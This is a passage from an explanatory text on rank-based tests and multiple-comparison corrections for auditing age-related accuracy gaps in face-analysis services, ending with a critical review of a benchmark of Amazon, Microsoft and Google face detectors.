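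The test's formula for the variability of U assumes that the two distributions are identical. In another of Karch's simulations, two normal distributions had the same mean, but one had four times the variance of the other, and one sample was twice as large as the other. The true θ was 0.5, yet about 9% of tests were significant at the 5% level, however large the samples. With these variances, the long-run rate of significant results is about 9% if the smaller group has the wider spread, 3% if the larger group has it, and 6% if the groups are the same size. An audit with only a few old people, whose errors are more scattered, would be an example of the first case.

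The Kruskal–Wallis test can also have the wrong false-positive rate when groups differ in spread. In simulations in *Rank-Based Procedures in Factorial Designs* (2016), the rate stayed close to the intended 5% when the groups differed in size but not in spread. It fell below 5% when the larger groups also had the larger spreads, and rose above 5% in other conditions.

False positives are less of a concern for absolute errors than for signed ones. Absolute errors cannot fall below zero, so a band with more scatter usually has larger absolute errors too, and a significant result is then correct. False positives are a concern mainly when the two bands' distributions have different shapes but neither band tends to have larger errors.

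### Dunn's test: one ranking for every pair

After a Kruskal–Wallis test, a tester can either rank each pair of bands afresh, as the rank-sum test does, or keep the original ranking of all the bands together. Olive Dunn proposed the second approach in 1964. For two bands i and j, and with N again the total across all bands,

z = (mean rank of i − mean rank of j) / √( N(N + 1)/12 × (1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ) )

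with an adjustment for ties similar to the one above. In the example the denominator is 3.08 for every pair. The mean ranks of B and C differ by 5.67, so z is 1.84 and p is 0.066, compared with 0.041 from the exact rank-sum test.

Dinno (2015), in *Nonparametric pairwise multiple comparisons in independent groups using Dunn's test*, argues that Dunn's test is the appropriate follow-up to a Kruskal–Wallis test, because ranking each pair afresh discards the ranks that the Kruskal–Wallis test used. Ranking all the bands together also guarantees a consistent order of bands, which separate rank-sum tests do not. Oku gives the example of three groups, (1, 6, 8), (2, 4, 9) and (3, 5, 7). The second group tends to have larger values than the first, the third larger than the second, and the first larger than the third, each time in five pairs out of nine. If these values were the errors for three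 age bands, the pairwise comparisons would not show any one band to be the least accurate.

The disadvantage is that the comparison of two bands depends on all the others. Suppose the service had been almost perfect for band A, with all six errors below one year. The errors in B and C would be unchanged, but people in both bands would lose the few places by which they had been ahead of people in A. The difference in mean rank between B and C would shrink from 5.67 to 4.33, and Dunn's p-value would rise from 0.066 to 0.16. The rank-sum p-value would stay at 0.041.

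Benavoli, Corani and Mangili object to this property in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015). For a related test that compares algorithms on matched data, they show that whether two algorithms differ significantly can depend on which others are in the study. They recommend tests that use only the two being compared. The objection applies equally to an age audit, because a finding that a service is less accurate at 65 than at 45 should not depend on whether the tester also included teenagers.

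Group sizes cause a further problem whenever all the bands are ranked together, because a large band influences everyone's rank more than a small one does. In Oku's three groups, the rank sums are all 15 and H is exactly zero. If one group had many more members with the same mix of values, the mean ranks would differ even though the underlying distributions had not changed. *Ranks and Pseudo-Ranks* (2018) uses similar cases to show that the Kruskal–Wallis test can give paradoxical results with groups of unequal size, and recommends "pseudo-ranks", which give every group equal weight.

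### The Brunner–Munzel test: unequal spreads

The Brunner–Munzel test, published in 2000, checks whether θ is 0.5 without assuming that the two distributions have the same spread or shape. It calculates the variability of its estimate of θ from the data instead of using the rank-sum test's fixed formula.

For each person in one band, the tester counts how many people in the other band have smaller errors. For the six people in C, the numbers of smaller errors in B are 3, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 6, with a variance of 1.77. For the six people in B, the numbers of smaller errors in C are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2, with a variance of 0.97. If v_B and v_C are these variances, the standard error s and the test statistic W are

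s² = v_B / (n_B × n_C²) + v_C / (n_B² × n_C)

W = (θ − 0.5) / s

In the example s is 0.112 and W is 3.21. The tester compares W with a t-distribution, whose degrees of freedom (9.2 here) also come from the two variances, and obtains p = 0.010. The three tests therefore give noticeably different results for the same people:

| Pair | Rank-sum (exact) | Dunn | Brunner–Munzel (t-distribution) |
|---|---|---|---|
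| A and B | 0.180 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| A and C | 0.0043 | 0.0025 | 0.0000003 |
| B and C | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.010 |

The Brunner–Munzel p-value for A and C is too small to be credible. Even if every error in C were larger than every error in A, the exact rank-sum p-value for six people against six would be 0.002. The two bands overlap in only one pair, so the estimated variability is very small, which makes W very large.

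For groups smaller than ten, Oku recommends a permutation version of the test, which calculates W for every division of the 12 people into two groups of six. For B and C, 30 of the 924 divisions give a W at least as extreme as the observed one, so p is 0.032. For A and C, the permutation p-value is 0.0043, the same as in the rank-sum test. Most of the Brunner–Munzel test's apparent advantage in the table was an artefact of the small samples.

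It performs well with larger groups. In Karch's simulations, its false positive rate never exceeded 6% at the 5% level, whereas the rank-sum test's ranged from 3.2% to 10.2% even in the largest samples. The two tests usually had nearly the same power, meaning the chance of detecting a real difference. With skewed data, however, the rank-sum test's power was up to ten percentage points higher, which matters here because absolute errors are skewed. But Karch compared power only where the rank-sum test's assumptions held, and a tester seldom knows in advance that they do.

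In small samples, the Brunner–Munzel test produces too many false positives, especially at the strict significance levels that corrections for multiple comparisons require. Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner (2025), in *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens-Fisher Problem with Compatible Confidence Intervals*, simulated 100,000 datasets for each of many combinations of distribution and sample size, and found that the excess was greater at a level of 0.005 than at 0.05. Their alternative, the C² test, estimates variability better and kept closer to the intended false-positive rate with almost the same power. They tested it only on groups of 15 or more, and it still produced slightly too many false positives on small samples of very skewed five-point ratings.

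The Brunner–Munzel test is the better default for comparing particular age bands once each band has a few dozen people, though C² is preferable at strict significance levels if the software offers it. The exact rank-sum test suits very small bands with similar spreads. Dunn's test is more useful for placing several bands of similar size on one scale after a Kruskal–Wallis test, or for checking a published study that gives only rank sums. All of these tests assume independent errors, so the audit's design has to account for repeated photographs of the same person; six photographs of one woman do not count as six people.

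### Right-or-wrong outcomes

Sometimes the only outcome is whether the service was right, for example whether it passed someone under the legal age or placed a face in the correct band. A rank test still works if the tester codes a correct answer as 0 and a wrong one as 1, but the ranking then consists of two enormous ties. The probability of superiority reduces to

θ = ½ + ½ × (p₂ − p₁)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of wrong answers in the two bands. With the adjustment for ties, the rank-sum formula reduces to

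z = (p₂ − p₁) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ) × √( (N − 1)/N )

where p is the share of wrong answers in both bands together. Apart from the last factor, which is almost 1 in any sizeable sample, this is the standard test for a difference between two proportions. Ranking adds nothing except an extra step.

Suppose that a service wrongly classifies 30 of 200 young adults and 60 of 200 old people. The test of proportions and the rank-sum test both give z = 3.59. Without the correction for ties, the rank-sum test would give only 2.59. The proportions are also much easier to interpret. They show that the service is wrong 15 percentage points more often for old people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 23 points, whereas a probability of superiority of 0.575 does not show that the error rate is twice as high. When the counts are very small, Fisher's exact test can compare the proportions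 without the normal approximation.

A tester who has errors in years should not reduce them to right or wrong just to use the simpler test. In the invented example, a tolerance of five years makes all six estimates in band A correct, but only two of the six in band C. Fisher's test on these counts gives p = 0.061, while the rank-sum test on the errors themselves gives p = 0.0043. Scoring estimates as right or wrong treats an error of 5.2 years the same as one of 11, and an error of 0.5 the same as one of 4.9.

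### The same photographs sent to two services

The tests so far compare different people. If a tester sends the same photographs to two services, the errors come in pairs, and they tend to rise and fall together because some faces are hard for any software. A paired test removes this shared difficulty by working with the difference between the two errors for each photograph. Here are the six people from band C with invented errors from a second service:

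| Person | Service 1 error | Service 2 error | Difference | Rank of difference, with its sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.1 | +0.7 | +2 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 5.2 | −0.3 | −1 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 4.5 | +2.2 | +4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 5.9 | +1.6 | +3 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 6.0 | +2.8 | +5 |
| 6 | 11.0 | 7.2 | +3.8 | +6 |

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the positive and negative ranks separately. The sums are 20 and 1. If the services were equally accurate, each rank would be as likely to be positive as negative, which gives 64 equally likely patterns of signs. Four of these patterns produce sums at least as lopsided as 20 and 1, so p = 4/64, or 0.063. A rank-sum test that wrongly treated the 12 errors as coming from 12 different people would give p = 0.24.

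The sign test is even simpler because it uses only the direction of each difference. Service 2 was more accurate for five people out of six. Six tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 14 times in 64, so p is 0.22. The sign test usually has less power than the signed-rank test because it ignores the sizes of the differences, but it needs fewer assumptions. The signed-rank test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero, which may not hold if one service is usually slightly better but occasionally much worse. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the sign test on the photographs that only one service got right is the exact form of McNemar's test.

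Neither paired test shows whether one service has a larger age gap than the other. If service 1's error were two years larger than service 2's at every age, service 1 would do worse in every band, but the two services would have the same age gap. To compare the gaps, the tester can calculate service 1's error minus service 2's for each photograph, then use a Brunner–Munzel or rank-sum test to compare these differences between the two age bands. If the differences tend to be larger for old people than for young adults, service 1 loses more accuracy with age than service 2.

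## Why and how are the p-values corrected?

Three age bands give three pairs to compare, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of bands. For k bands it is

k(k − 1)/2

The Adience photograph collection has eight age bands, so comparing every pair takes 28 tests. Even if a service were equally accurate at every age, each test at a significance level of 0.05 would have a 5% chance of a false positive. If the 28 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%.

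The tests are not independent, because each band appears in seven of the 28 pairs. If the people aged 60 or over in a sample happen to have faces whose ages are unusually hard to estimate, all seven comparisons with that band shift together, so false positives tend to occur in clusters. With eight large bands of equal size and no correction, this lowers the chance of reporting at least one nonexistent gap to about 51%, but the average number of false positives is still 28 × 0.05, or 1.4.

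### What the corrections limit

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests, which statisticians call a family. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient standard. If R results are significant and V of them are false positives, then

family-wise error rate = P(V ≥ 1)

false discovery rate = average of V/R, with V/R set to 0 when R = 0

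An audit that found 20 real gaps and one false gap would count as a failure under the family-wise standard, though only 1/21 of its discoveries would be false. If the service has no gaps, every significant result is false, so the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate are equal.

Shaffer (1995), in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, warns that a family-wise error rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of the significant results are false. The rate also doesn't reflect how many false positives occur in the same study. If five studies in 100 contain false positives, the rate is 5% whether each of the five contains one or ten (Frane, 2019, *Some clarifications regarding power and Type I error control for pairwise comparisons*).

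### Three procedures

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance level by the number of tests, m. Equivalently, the tester multiplies each p-value by m, capping the result at 1, and compares it with 0.05. The correction is named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, but *Etymologia* (2015) credits it to Olive Dunn, who also devised Dunn's test. The correction works because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. If m₀ of the null hypotheses are true, the chance of at least one false positive is at most m₀ × 0.05/m, and so never more than 0.05. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

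*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) describes a method that starts with the same limit but raises it after each significant result. The tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05. The tester stops at the first p-value above its limit and treats that result and all the remaining ones as non-significant.

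In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for m tests, the tester compares the largest p-value with 0.05, the next largest with 0.05 × (m − 1)/m, and so on down to 0.05/m for the smallest. The tester stops at the first p-value that is within its limit and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

The table shows all three applied to the exact rank-sum p-values from the invented example, in which band A is ages 18–29, B is 40–49 and C is 65 and over. An adjusted p-value is the lowest significance level at which the whole procedure would reject the corresponding null hypothesis.

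| Pair | Raw p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.0043 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| B and C | 0.041 | 0.123 | 0.082 | 0.062 |
| A and B | 0.180 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

For B and C, Bonferroni multiplies the raw p-value by 3, Holm by 2 and Benjamini–Hochberg by 3/2. The difference between the youngest and oldest age bands remains significant after every correction. The difference between people in their forties and people aged 65 and over is significant before correction but not after any of the three.

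Holm's procedure is never less powerful than Bonferroni's, because none of its limits is below 0.05/m, so any result that passes Bonferroni also passes Holm. Relaxing the limits is safe because only true null hypotheses can produce false positives. If m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true, the procedure can reject at most m − m₀ false ones before it reaches a true one, and at that point the limit is no higher than 0.05/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ p-values falls below that limit is at most 5%.

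The gain can be considerable when some differences are obvious. Holm gives an example of ten independent tests with four true null hypotheses, four very large effects and two moderate ones. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects with a probability of 0.439, and Holm's procedure does so with 0.565. R Documentation's *Adjust P-values for Multiple Comparisons*, the manual page for a widely used statistics program, says there seems to be no reason to use unmodified Bonferroni. Bonferroni's remaining advantage is that it extends easily to confidence intervals, which Holm acknowledges his method cannot make narrower.

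Benjamini–Hochberg is even more powerful. In a trial of heart attack treatments with 15 comparisons, three results were significant under Bonferroni's limit of 0.0033, but a reduction in deaths (p = 0.0095) was not. The reduction was significant under Benjamini–Hochberg because it had the fourth-smallest p-value, for which the limit was 0.013.

The disadvantage of Benjamini–Hochberg is that one pair's result can depend on another pair's p-value. If the p-value for A and B had been 0.045 instead of 0.180, all three differences would have passed, including the one between B and C, whose p-value would still be 0.041. Under Holm, only the difference between A and C would have passed. Holm is the better choice when auditors will accuse a provider of a particular gap, since a reader may act on that one claim. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for gaps to retest on new photographs.

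### Does a Kruskal–Wallis test protect the pairs?

Some testers use the Kruskal–Wallis test as a gate. They compare pairs only if it is significant, and then leave the pairwise p-values uncorrected. With exactly three bands, Frane explains, this is enough to control the family-wise error rate:

- If all three bands have the same distribution of errors, the gate opens only 5% of the time.
- If two bands are the same and one differs, only one null hypothesis is true, so only one test can give a false positive.
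- If all three differ, no false positive is possible.

In the example, the Kruskal–Wallis test was significant (p = 0.0095), so the difference between B and C also counts as significant at p = 0.041. The same difference was not significant under any of the three corrections above. Both approaches are legitimate for three bands, but a tester who chooses between them after seeing the p-values can pick the one that gives the preferred conclusion. Frane's argument also requires that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. This is true when matching means having identical distributions, but it can fail under the weaker null hypothesis that the probability of superiority is 0.5.

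The protection fails with four or more bands. Suppose that a service is much less accurate for people of 60 and over but equally accurate for seven younger bands. The Kruskal–Wallis test will almost always be significant, correctly, but this also allows the 21 comparisons between the younger bands, which do not differ. With large bands of equal size, the chance of at least one false positive among those 21 is about 44%. For six groups, the textbook chapter *Multiple Comparisons* gives a maximum of around 29%, from work by Anthony Hayter.

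The Kruskal–Wallis test is still useful as a single test of whether accuracy varies with age, and it may detect a pattern spread over many bands when no single pair passes a strict threshold. But the pairwise tests need their own correction. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used both steps to study how blur and other image noise affect face detectors, running Kruskal–Wallis tests first and then pairwise rank-sum tests with "Bonferroni-Holm corrections". Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate without requiring a significant Kruskal–Wallis result first, so adding that requirement can only make the pairwise results more cautious.

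### Which tests belong in the family?

Eight age bands make 28 pairs, so an audit of three providers on four photograph collections, each with eight bands, would involve 28 × 3 × 4 = 336 tests. The Bonferroni limit is 0.0018 if the family is the 28 pairs for one provider and one collection, but 0.00015 if it is all 336 tests. Shaffer calls the choice of family perhaps the most crucial decision. A US report on school achievement compared 40 states and other jurisdictions and tested each of the 780 pairs at 0.05/780. An official interested only in how one state compared with the others could reasonably have used 0.05/39. Some differences that were not significant in the national report would then have been significant.

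*Adjusting for multiple testing* (2001) recommends correcting for all the tests that contribute to one final conclusion and decision. If the conclusion is that a particular provider's service has an age gap on a particular collection, the correction covers the 28 pairwise tests for that provider and collection. If the auditor will announce that at least one of the three providers has a gap on at least one collection, a false positive in any of the 336 tests could make that statement false, so the correction must cover all of them. Correcting only within each provider and collection would leave up to a 5% chance of a false positive in each of the 12 combinations.

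The auditor can avoid the larger correction by claiming a gap between two given bands only when it is significant in all four collections. Under that rule, adding collections does not create more chances of a false claim. *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem* (Frane, 2020) makes this point about drug trials that must succeed on every outcome. Dooley and colleagues took the looser approach of looking for trends across their four collections. They described the resulting claims as qualitative, so their correction does not cover them.

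Unpublished tests are harder to count. A tester might try several tolerances, age-band boundaries and rules for excluding blurred faces, then publish only the clearest result. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* simulated medical data with no real association and analysed each dataset in 48 ways. At least one analysis gave a false positive in about 70% of datasets of 100 patients and 76% of datasets of 3,000. The study's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with those from randomly reshuffled data, kept the rate at 5% and was less strict than Bonferroni. The correction works only if the tester records every analysis.

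### What the correction costs

In small samples, a correction can make a significant result impossible. For two bands of six people, the lowest possible exact p-value is 0.0022, which requires every error in one band to be larger than every error in the other. With 28 pairs, even this p-value would be above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0018, which is also Holm's first limit. Seven people in each band would be just enough to make a significant result possible. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, one completely separated pair of six-person bands would not be significant on its own, but two would be, because the limit for the second-smallest p-value is 0.0036.

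Larger samples help offset the stricter threshold. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given gap, a test at 0.0018 needs about twice as many people as a test at 0.05. Expanding the family from 28 tests to 336 requires only about 37% more people than that, so an audit with thousands of photographs has little reason to define its family narrowly.

Bonferroni is also slightly stricter than necessary because it ignores the overlap between pairs. For eight large, equal bands with no real differences, the actual family-wise error rate is about 4% instead of the permitted 5%. Tukey's method, a procedure for comparing averages, takes the overlap into account. In the *Multiple Comparisons* example of potato yields under six treatments, the smallest significant difference was 111.1 pounds with Bonferroni and 105.9 pounds with Tukey's method.

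### The case against correcting

Many epidemiologists reject these corrections. Kenneth Rothman made the best-known case against them in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He argues that corrections rest on a "universal null hypothesis" in which chance is the first explanation for everything observed, whereas scientists assume that nature follows regular laws. He adds that reducing false positives means missing more real effects, and that researchers should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong. He still held this view in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* (2014).

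Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, adds that the interpretation of a finding should not depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. In the invented example, an auditor who compared only people in their forties with people of 65 and over would report a significant gap (p = 0.041), but an auditor who also tested people aged 18 to 29 from the same photographs would not report that gap as significant. Perneger recommends simply describing which tests were done and why.

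Frane replies that false positives can occur even when only some of the null hypotheses are true. Two true ones are enough to raise the family-wise error rate to nearly twice the intended level. Bonferroni and Holm also support conclusions about individual pairs, not only about whether any difference exists. To reduce missed effects, Frane recommends a larger sample.

Rothman's argument is partly persuasive for age estimation, since no service is likely to have exactly the same error distribution in two age bands. If every null hypothesis is slightly false, a strict false positive cannot occur. But when the real differences are tiny, the wrong age band can easily appear less accurate in a sample, and there would be many chances for this mistake in an uncorrected audit of 28 pairs.

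Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, trace the paradox of the two auditors to two uses of the p-value. It needs no correction when used to measure the evidence in one set of data, but it does when used to limit wrong decisions over many repetitions of a study. The correction then depends on what the researcher intended to test. An audit can serve both uses by publishing the raw p-values and the number of tests alongside the corrected results.

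How strict the correction should be depends on the consequences of a false positive and of a missed difference, as Greenland and Hofman (2019) argue in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*. A developer looking for weak spots in its own model loses little by rechecking a difference that turns out not to be real. But a published claim that a named company's product is less accurate for old people can affect contracts and regulation, so the difference should remain significant after correction.

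### Naming a few comparisons in advance

The easiest way to reduce the correction is to run fewer tests. If an auditor chooses 25–35 as a reference band and compares each of the other seven Adience bands with it, the Bonferroni limit rises from 0.0018 to 0.0071. A single main comparison needs no correction, so the p-value of 0.041 in the invented example would have counted as significant if the tester had named B and C as the only comparison of interest.

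The age groups to compare must be chosen before anyone sees the results, because picking the largest gap afterwards amounts to testing every pair. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, advice from a dental journal, recommends choosing one main outcome and stating the correction method in the study protocol. Several comparisons still need correction even if they were planned, although Frane notes that many textbooks teach otherwise.

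An auditor can also give the most important comparison a larger share of the permitted error. In Holm's weighted version, the comparison between 15–24 and 25–35 could have a weight of 27 and the other 27 pairs a weight of 1 each. The weights total 54, so the main comparison would start with a p-value limit of 0.05 × 27/54, or 0.025, and each of the others with 0.0009. Alternatively, the auditor can fix the order of the comparisons in the protocol and test each at the full 0.05, stopping at the first that is not significant. This also keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%, but a non-significant result rules out any claim about the comparisons after it.

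## What did pairwise tests on Amazon, Microsoft and Google find?

In 2021 Dooley and colleagues, a team of university researchers, ran a large benchmark of face detection, rather than age estimation, on services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It measured whether damage to a photograph, such as blur or noise, impairs face detection more at some ages than at others. The researchers later analysed the results with a Kruskal–Wallis test followed by rank-sum tests on every pair of age bands. Only Amazon's service returned ages in this benchmark, because Google's never does and the researchers chose a Microsoft detection model that does not.

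The results still matter to anyone auditing age estimates, because a service can't estimate the age of a face it doesn't detect. They also show how the statistical procedure behaves with millions of images. The work appeared in three versions. The first, from 2021, covered only the commercial services. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) added three academic detectors, and the final version, from November 2022, combined the two studies and reanalysed them.

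### How the benchmark worked

The academic detectors were MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face, all with published code. Dooley and colleagues selected 66,662 photographs from four collections, with at most 1,500 from any one combination of age, gender and other labels.

| Collection | Photographs | Age groups | Pairs of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | 14,919 | 8 | 28 |
| Casual Conversations | 21,444 | 3 | 3 |
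| MIAP | 8,194 | 4, including "unknown" | 6 |
| UTKFace | 22,105 | 4 | 6 |

The researchers made 75 damaged copies of each photograph by applying 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. The damage included several types of blur and grainy noise, artificial snow and fog, pixelation and heavy file compression. Including the originals, there were 5,066,312 images, and the whole experiment cost about $17,500.

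Because none of the collections came with correct boxes around the faces, the researchers treated each system's output on the undamaged photograph as correct and measured how much its output on the damaged copies differed. Their score, average precision, is based on the overlap between two boxes, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The researchers compared this overlap with ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. If a photograph contains one face and the system draws one box on the damaged copy with an overlap of 0.72, the box passes five of the ten thresholds and scores 0.5. A missed face scores 0.

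This measures sensitivity to damage, not accuracy. A detector that drew its box in the same wrong place in both the original and the damaged copy would get a perfect score. This probably happened rarely, since Dooley and colleagues put errors on the undamaged photographs at well under 1%. But the score cannot show whether a system detects old people's faces less accurately in good photographs.

On Adience, the average scores were 87.6% for Microsoft, 86.2% for Google and 82.5% for Amazon. The academic models' scores ranged much more widely, from 92.8% for MogFace to 54.9% for TinaFace.

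### Which age bands differed?

Across the three commercial services and four collections, Dooley and colleagues report a significant difference in 126 of 129 pairs of age groups. Two of the three exceptions are among Adience's eight age bands.

| System | Adience bands that did not differ significantly | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None | |
| Microsoft | 3–7 and 46–59 | 0.118 |
| Google | 15–24 and 25–35 | 0.134 |
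| MogFace | 0–2 and 60+ | 0.198 |
| | 3–7 and 46–59 | 0.524 |
| | 8–14 and 15–24 | 0.945 |
| TinaFace | None | |
| YOLO5Face | 0–2 and 3–7 | 0.226 |

The third commercial exception is Microsoft's result on UTKFace, where people aged 19–45 and 45–64 did not differ (p = 0.570).

The researchers conclude that results were always significantly worst for the oldest group. The p-values for the commercial services on Adience are consistent with this, since results for people aged 60 and over differ significantly from those for all seven younger bands. However, the appendix gives no averages for the bands, so only the text gives the direction of each difference. The conclusion is too strong for MogFace, whose results for people aged 60 and over did not differ significantly from those for babies and toddlers.

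Sensitivity to damage did not simply rise with age. Microsoft's detector was about as sensitive for children aged 3 to 7 as for people aged 46 to 59, but its sensitivity for those children differed significantly from its sensitivity for every age group in between.

### How large were the gaps?

The 2021 version partly answers this question, which p-values do not. In it, Dooley and colleagues used a simpler score, counting an error whenever a system found a different number of faces in the damaged copy than in the original. To check this score, they drew boxes by hand around every face in 772 photographs and found a correlation of 0.91 between errors in the count and a precision score based on the boxes.

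They then used logistic regression to model the odds of an error, which are the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error. An error rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. The table gives the odds for five Adience age bands relative to the odds for children aged 0–2.

| Band | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–7 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 8–14 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
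| 25–35 | 1.42 | 1.29 | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| 46–59 | 1.27 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 60+ | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.31 |

The odds of an error were therefore 31% higher for the oldest band than for the youngest. The gap in error rates was modest. Another regression in the same paper implies that the services made errors on roughly 17% of damaged copies for the youngest band and 21% for the oldest. Amazon, however, had higher odds of error for people aged 25–35 than for the oldest band, people aged 60 and over.

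The gap was much larger in some other photographs. MIAP contains whole scenes, often with several people, while Adience contains cropped faces. In MIAP, Amazon's odds of an error were about 2.6 times as high for older people as for middle-aged people. Microsoft's were 1.4 times as high, and Google's were almost the same for both groups. The January 2022 version therefore lists Google on MIAP as the only exception to the bias against older people. The final version, which uses a new score, has no such exception.

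The change of score altered other results too. In the 2021 version, Amazon's odds of error did not differ significantly between ages 0–2 and 8–14, but in the final version the p-value for this pair is practically zero. Microsoft's odds of error in the 2021 version were significantly higher, by about 26%, for ages 46–59 than for ages 3–7, but the final version found no significant difference. Damage to the photographs may have seldom made Microsoft's software lose a small child's face but often shifted the box around it, which would affect the overlap score but not the count. Both analyses used the same photographs and the same kinds of damage, so whether two age bands differed significantly depended partly on how the researchers defined an error.

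### Were the commercial services more biased?

Dooley and colleagues changed their conclusion between versions of their paper. In January 2022, they concluded that commercial models were "always as biased or more biased than an academic model". They had made six comparisons, covering gender and age gaps in each of three collections. In four of them, an academic model had a significantly smaller gap than every commercial service, and in the other two an academic model tied for the smallest.

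The fact that an academic model had the smallest gap is weak evidence about which kind of system is less biased. With three commercial and three academic systems, an academic model would have the smallest gap about half the time even if the two kinds were equally biased. The comparison also leaves out the academic models with large gaps. On MIAP, the odds of a perfect score with YOLO5Face were 3.34 times as high for middle-aged people as for older people, compared with 1.10 times as high with TinaFace.

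In the final version, Dooley and colleagues are more cautious and report no systematic difference between commercial and academic systems in the size of the gaps. For age, an academic model had the largest gap in three of the four collections, though academic models also had some of the smallest gaps. The researchers still criticise the companies, arguing that firms with such resources should do better than academic models built without any attention to fairness. That standard is reasonable, but the data do not show that commercial services treat old people worse than academic models do.

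### Can the p-values be trusted?

The final version is unclear about its correction for multiple comparisons. The main text refers to Holm's method, but the appendix captions refer to Bonferroni. The captions are probably wrong. Some of the tables compare all 15 kinds of damage, which makes 105 pairs, and with that many pairs Bonferroni turns every raw p-value above 0.0095 into 1. These tables contain no 1s, and they include values such as 0.450, 0.730 and 0.963. Such values could come from Holm's method or from uncorrected tests.

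For most age bands this makes no difference, because the p-values are so small. It matters for the comparison of Google's results for ages 46–59 with those for 60 and over, where the printed p-value is 0.003. If that value is uncorrected, Holm's method would raise it to 0.009, which is still significant, but Bonferroni would raise it to 0.084, which is not. The finding that Google's detector was significantly worst for the oldest Adience band would then depend on the choice of correction.

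Most of the p-values are given as 0. These tests can produce extremely small p-values but never exactly zero, so the zeros result from rounding. Readers cannot use them to tell whether one comparison is stronger than another, or to calculate the probability of superiority, which the paper does not report.

A more serious problem is that the tests may have counted the damaged copies of one photograph as independent observations. Dooley and colleagues did so in their 2021 regressions. The regression for Amazon on Adience has 1,133,844 observations, which is 14,919 photographs times 76 versions of each.

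The final version gives no sample sizes for its rank tests, but the p-values suggest that the team again treated each damaged copy of a photograph as a separate observation. For Amazon, the p-values for all 28 pairs of age bands are below 0.000005. If the tests had used one score per photograph, a p-value that small would require a probability of superiority of about 0.54 between the two largest bands, and more between smaller ones. For all eight bands to differ by that much, the probability of superiority between the best and worst bands would have to be nearly 0.8. The error rates from 2021 suggest a much smaller gap.

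If all 76 versions of a photograph always gave the same result, counting them separately would inflate the test statistic by a factor of √76, or about 8.7. Dividing the test statistics from the 2021 regressions by 8.7 gives a rough check of this worst case. For the comparison of people aged 60 and over with children aged 0–2, Amazon's statistic falls from 26.1 to 3.0 (p ≈ 0.003) and those of Microsoft and Google fall from about 19 to 2.2 (p ≈ 0.03). After a Bonferroni correction for the seven comparisons with the youngest band, the gap would still be significant for Amazon but not for Microsoft or Google. The true inflation is smaller because versions of the same photograph can give different results. For example, blur may hide a face that snow leaves visible.

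Some people also appear in many photographs. Casual Conversations consists of frames from videos of paid actors, and the 64 people in it who chose "other" as their gender or gave no answer seem to account for 966 photographs, about 15 each. Treating every photograph as a different person overstates the evidence, even without the damaged copies.

The age bands are uncertain because only Casual Conversations uses self-reported ages, while the labels in the other three collections reflect how old someone looks. In MIAP, the score also covers every face in the scene, so a low score for a photograph labelled "older" may reflect a missed child in the background.

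### Amazon's age estimates

The 2021 version includes a short analysis of age estimates, for Amazon only. Dooley and colleagues compared the midpoint of each estimated age range with the person's true age. They report that estimates were off by an average of 5.9 years on undamaged photographs in Casual Conversations and 8.3 years on damaged ones, an increase of about 40%.

The figures of 5.9 and 8.3 years are probably averages of signed differences, not mean absolute errors (MAEs). The paper's regression of the age difference on the person's age, gender, skin type, lighting and type of damage gives negative values for young adults. For a 25-year-old woman with lighter skin in a bright, undamaged photograph, the fitted value is −4.3 years. This suggests that the regression uses signed differences. Its 15 coefficients for damage average 2.5 years, which almost matches the rise from 5.9 to 8.3,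 so those two figures probably average the same differences. If so, the true MAE is higher than 5.9 years.

The regression also points to a strong age effect, with the difference rising by 0.63 years for each additional year of age, from −4.3 years at 25 to +21 at 65 for otherwise similar women. The paper doesn't say which age was subtracted from which. If the difference is true age minus estimated age, Amazon's service overestimated the ages of young adults and greatly underestimated those of old people, which is the usual pattern. A straight line is a crude model, so the 21-year figure is only a rough guide.

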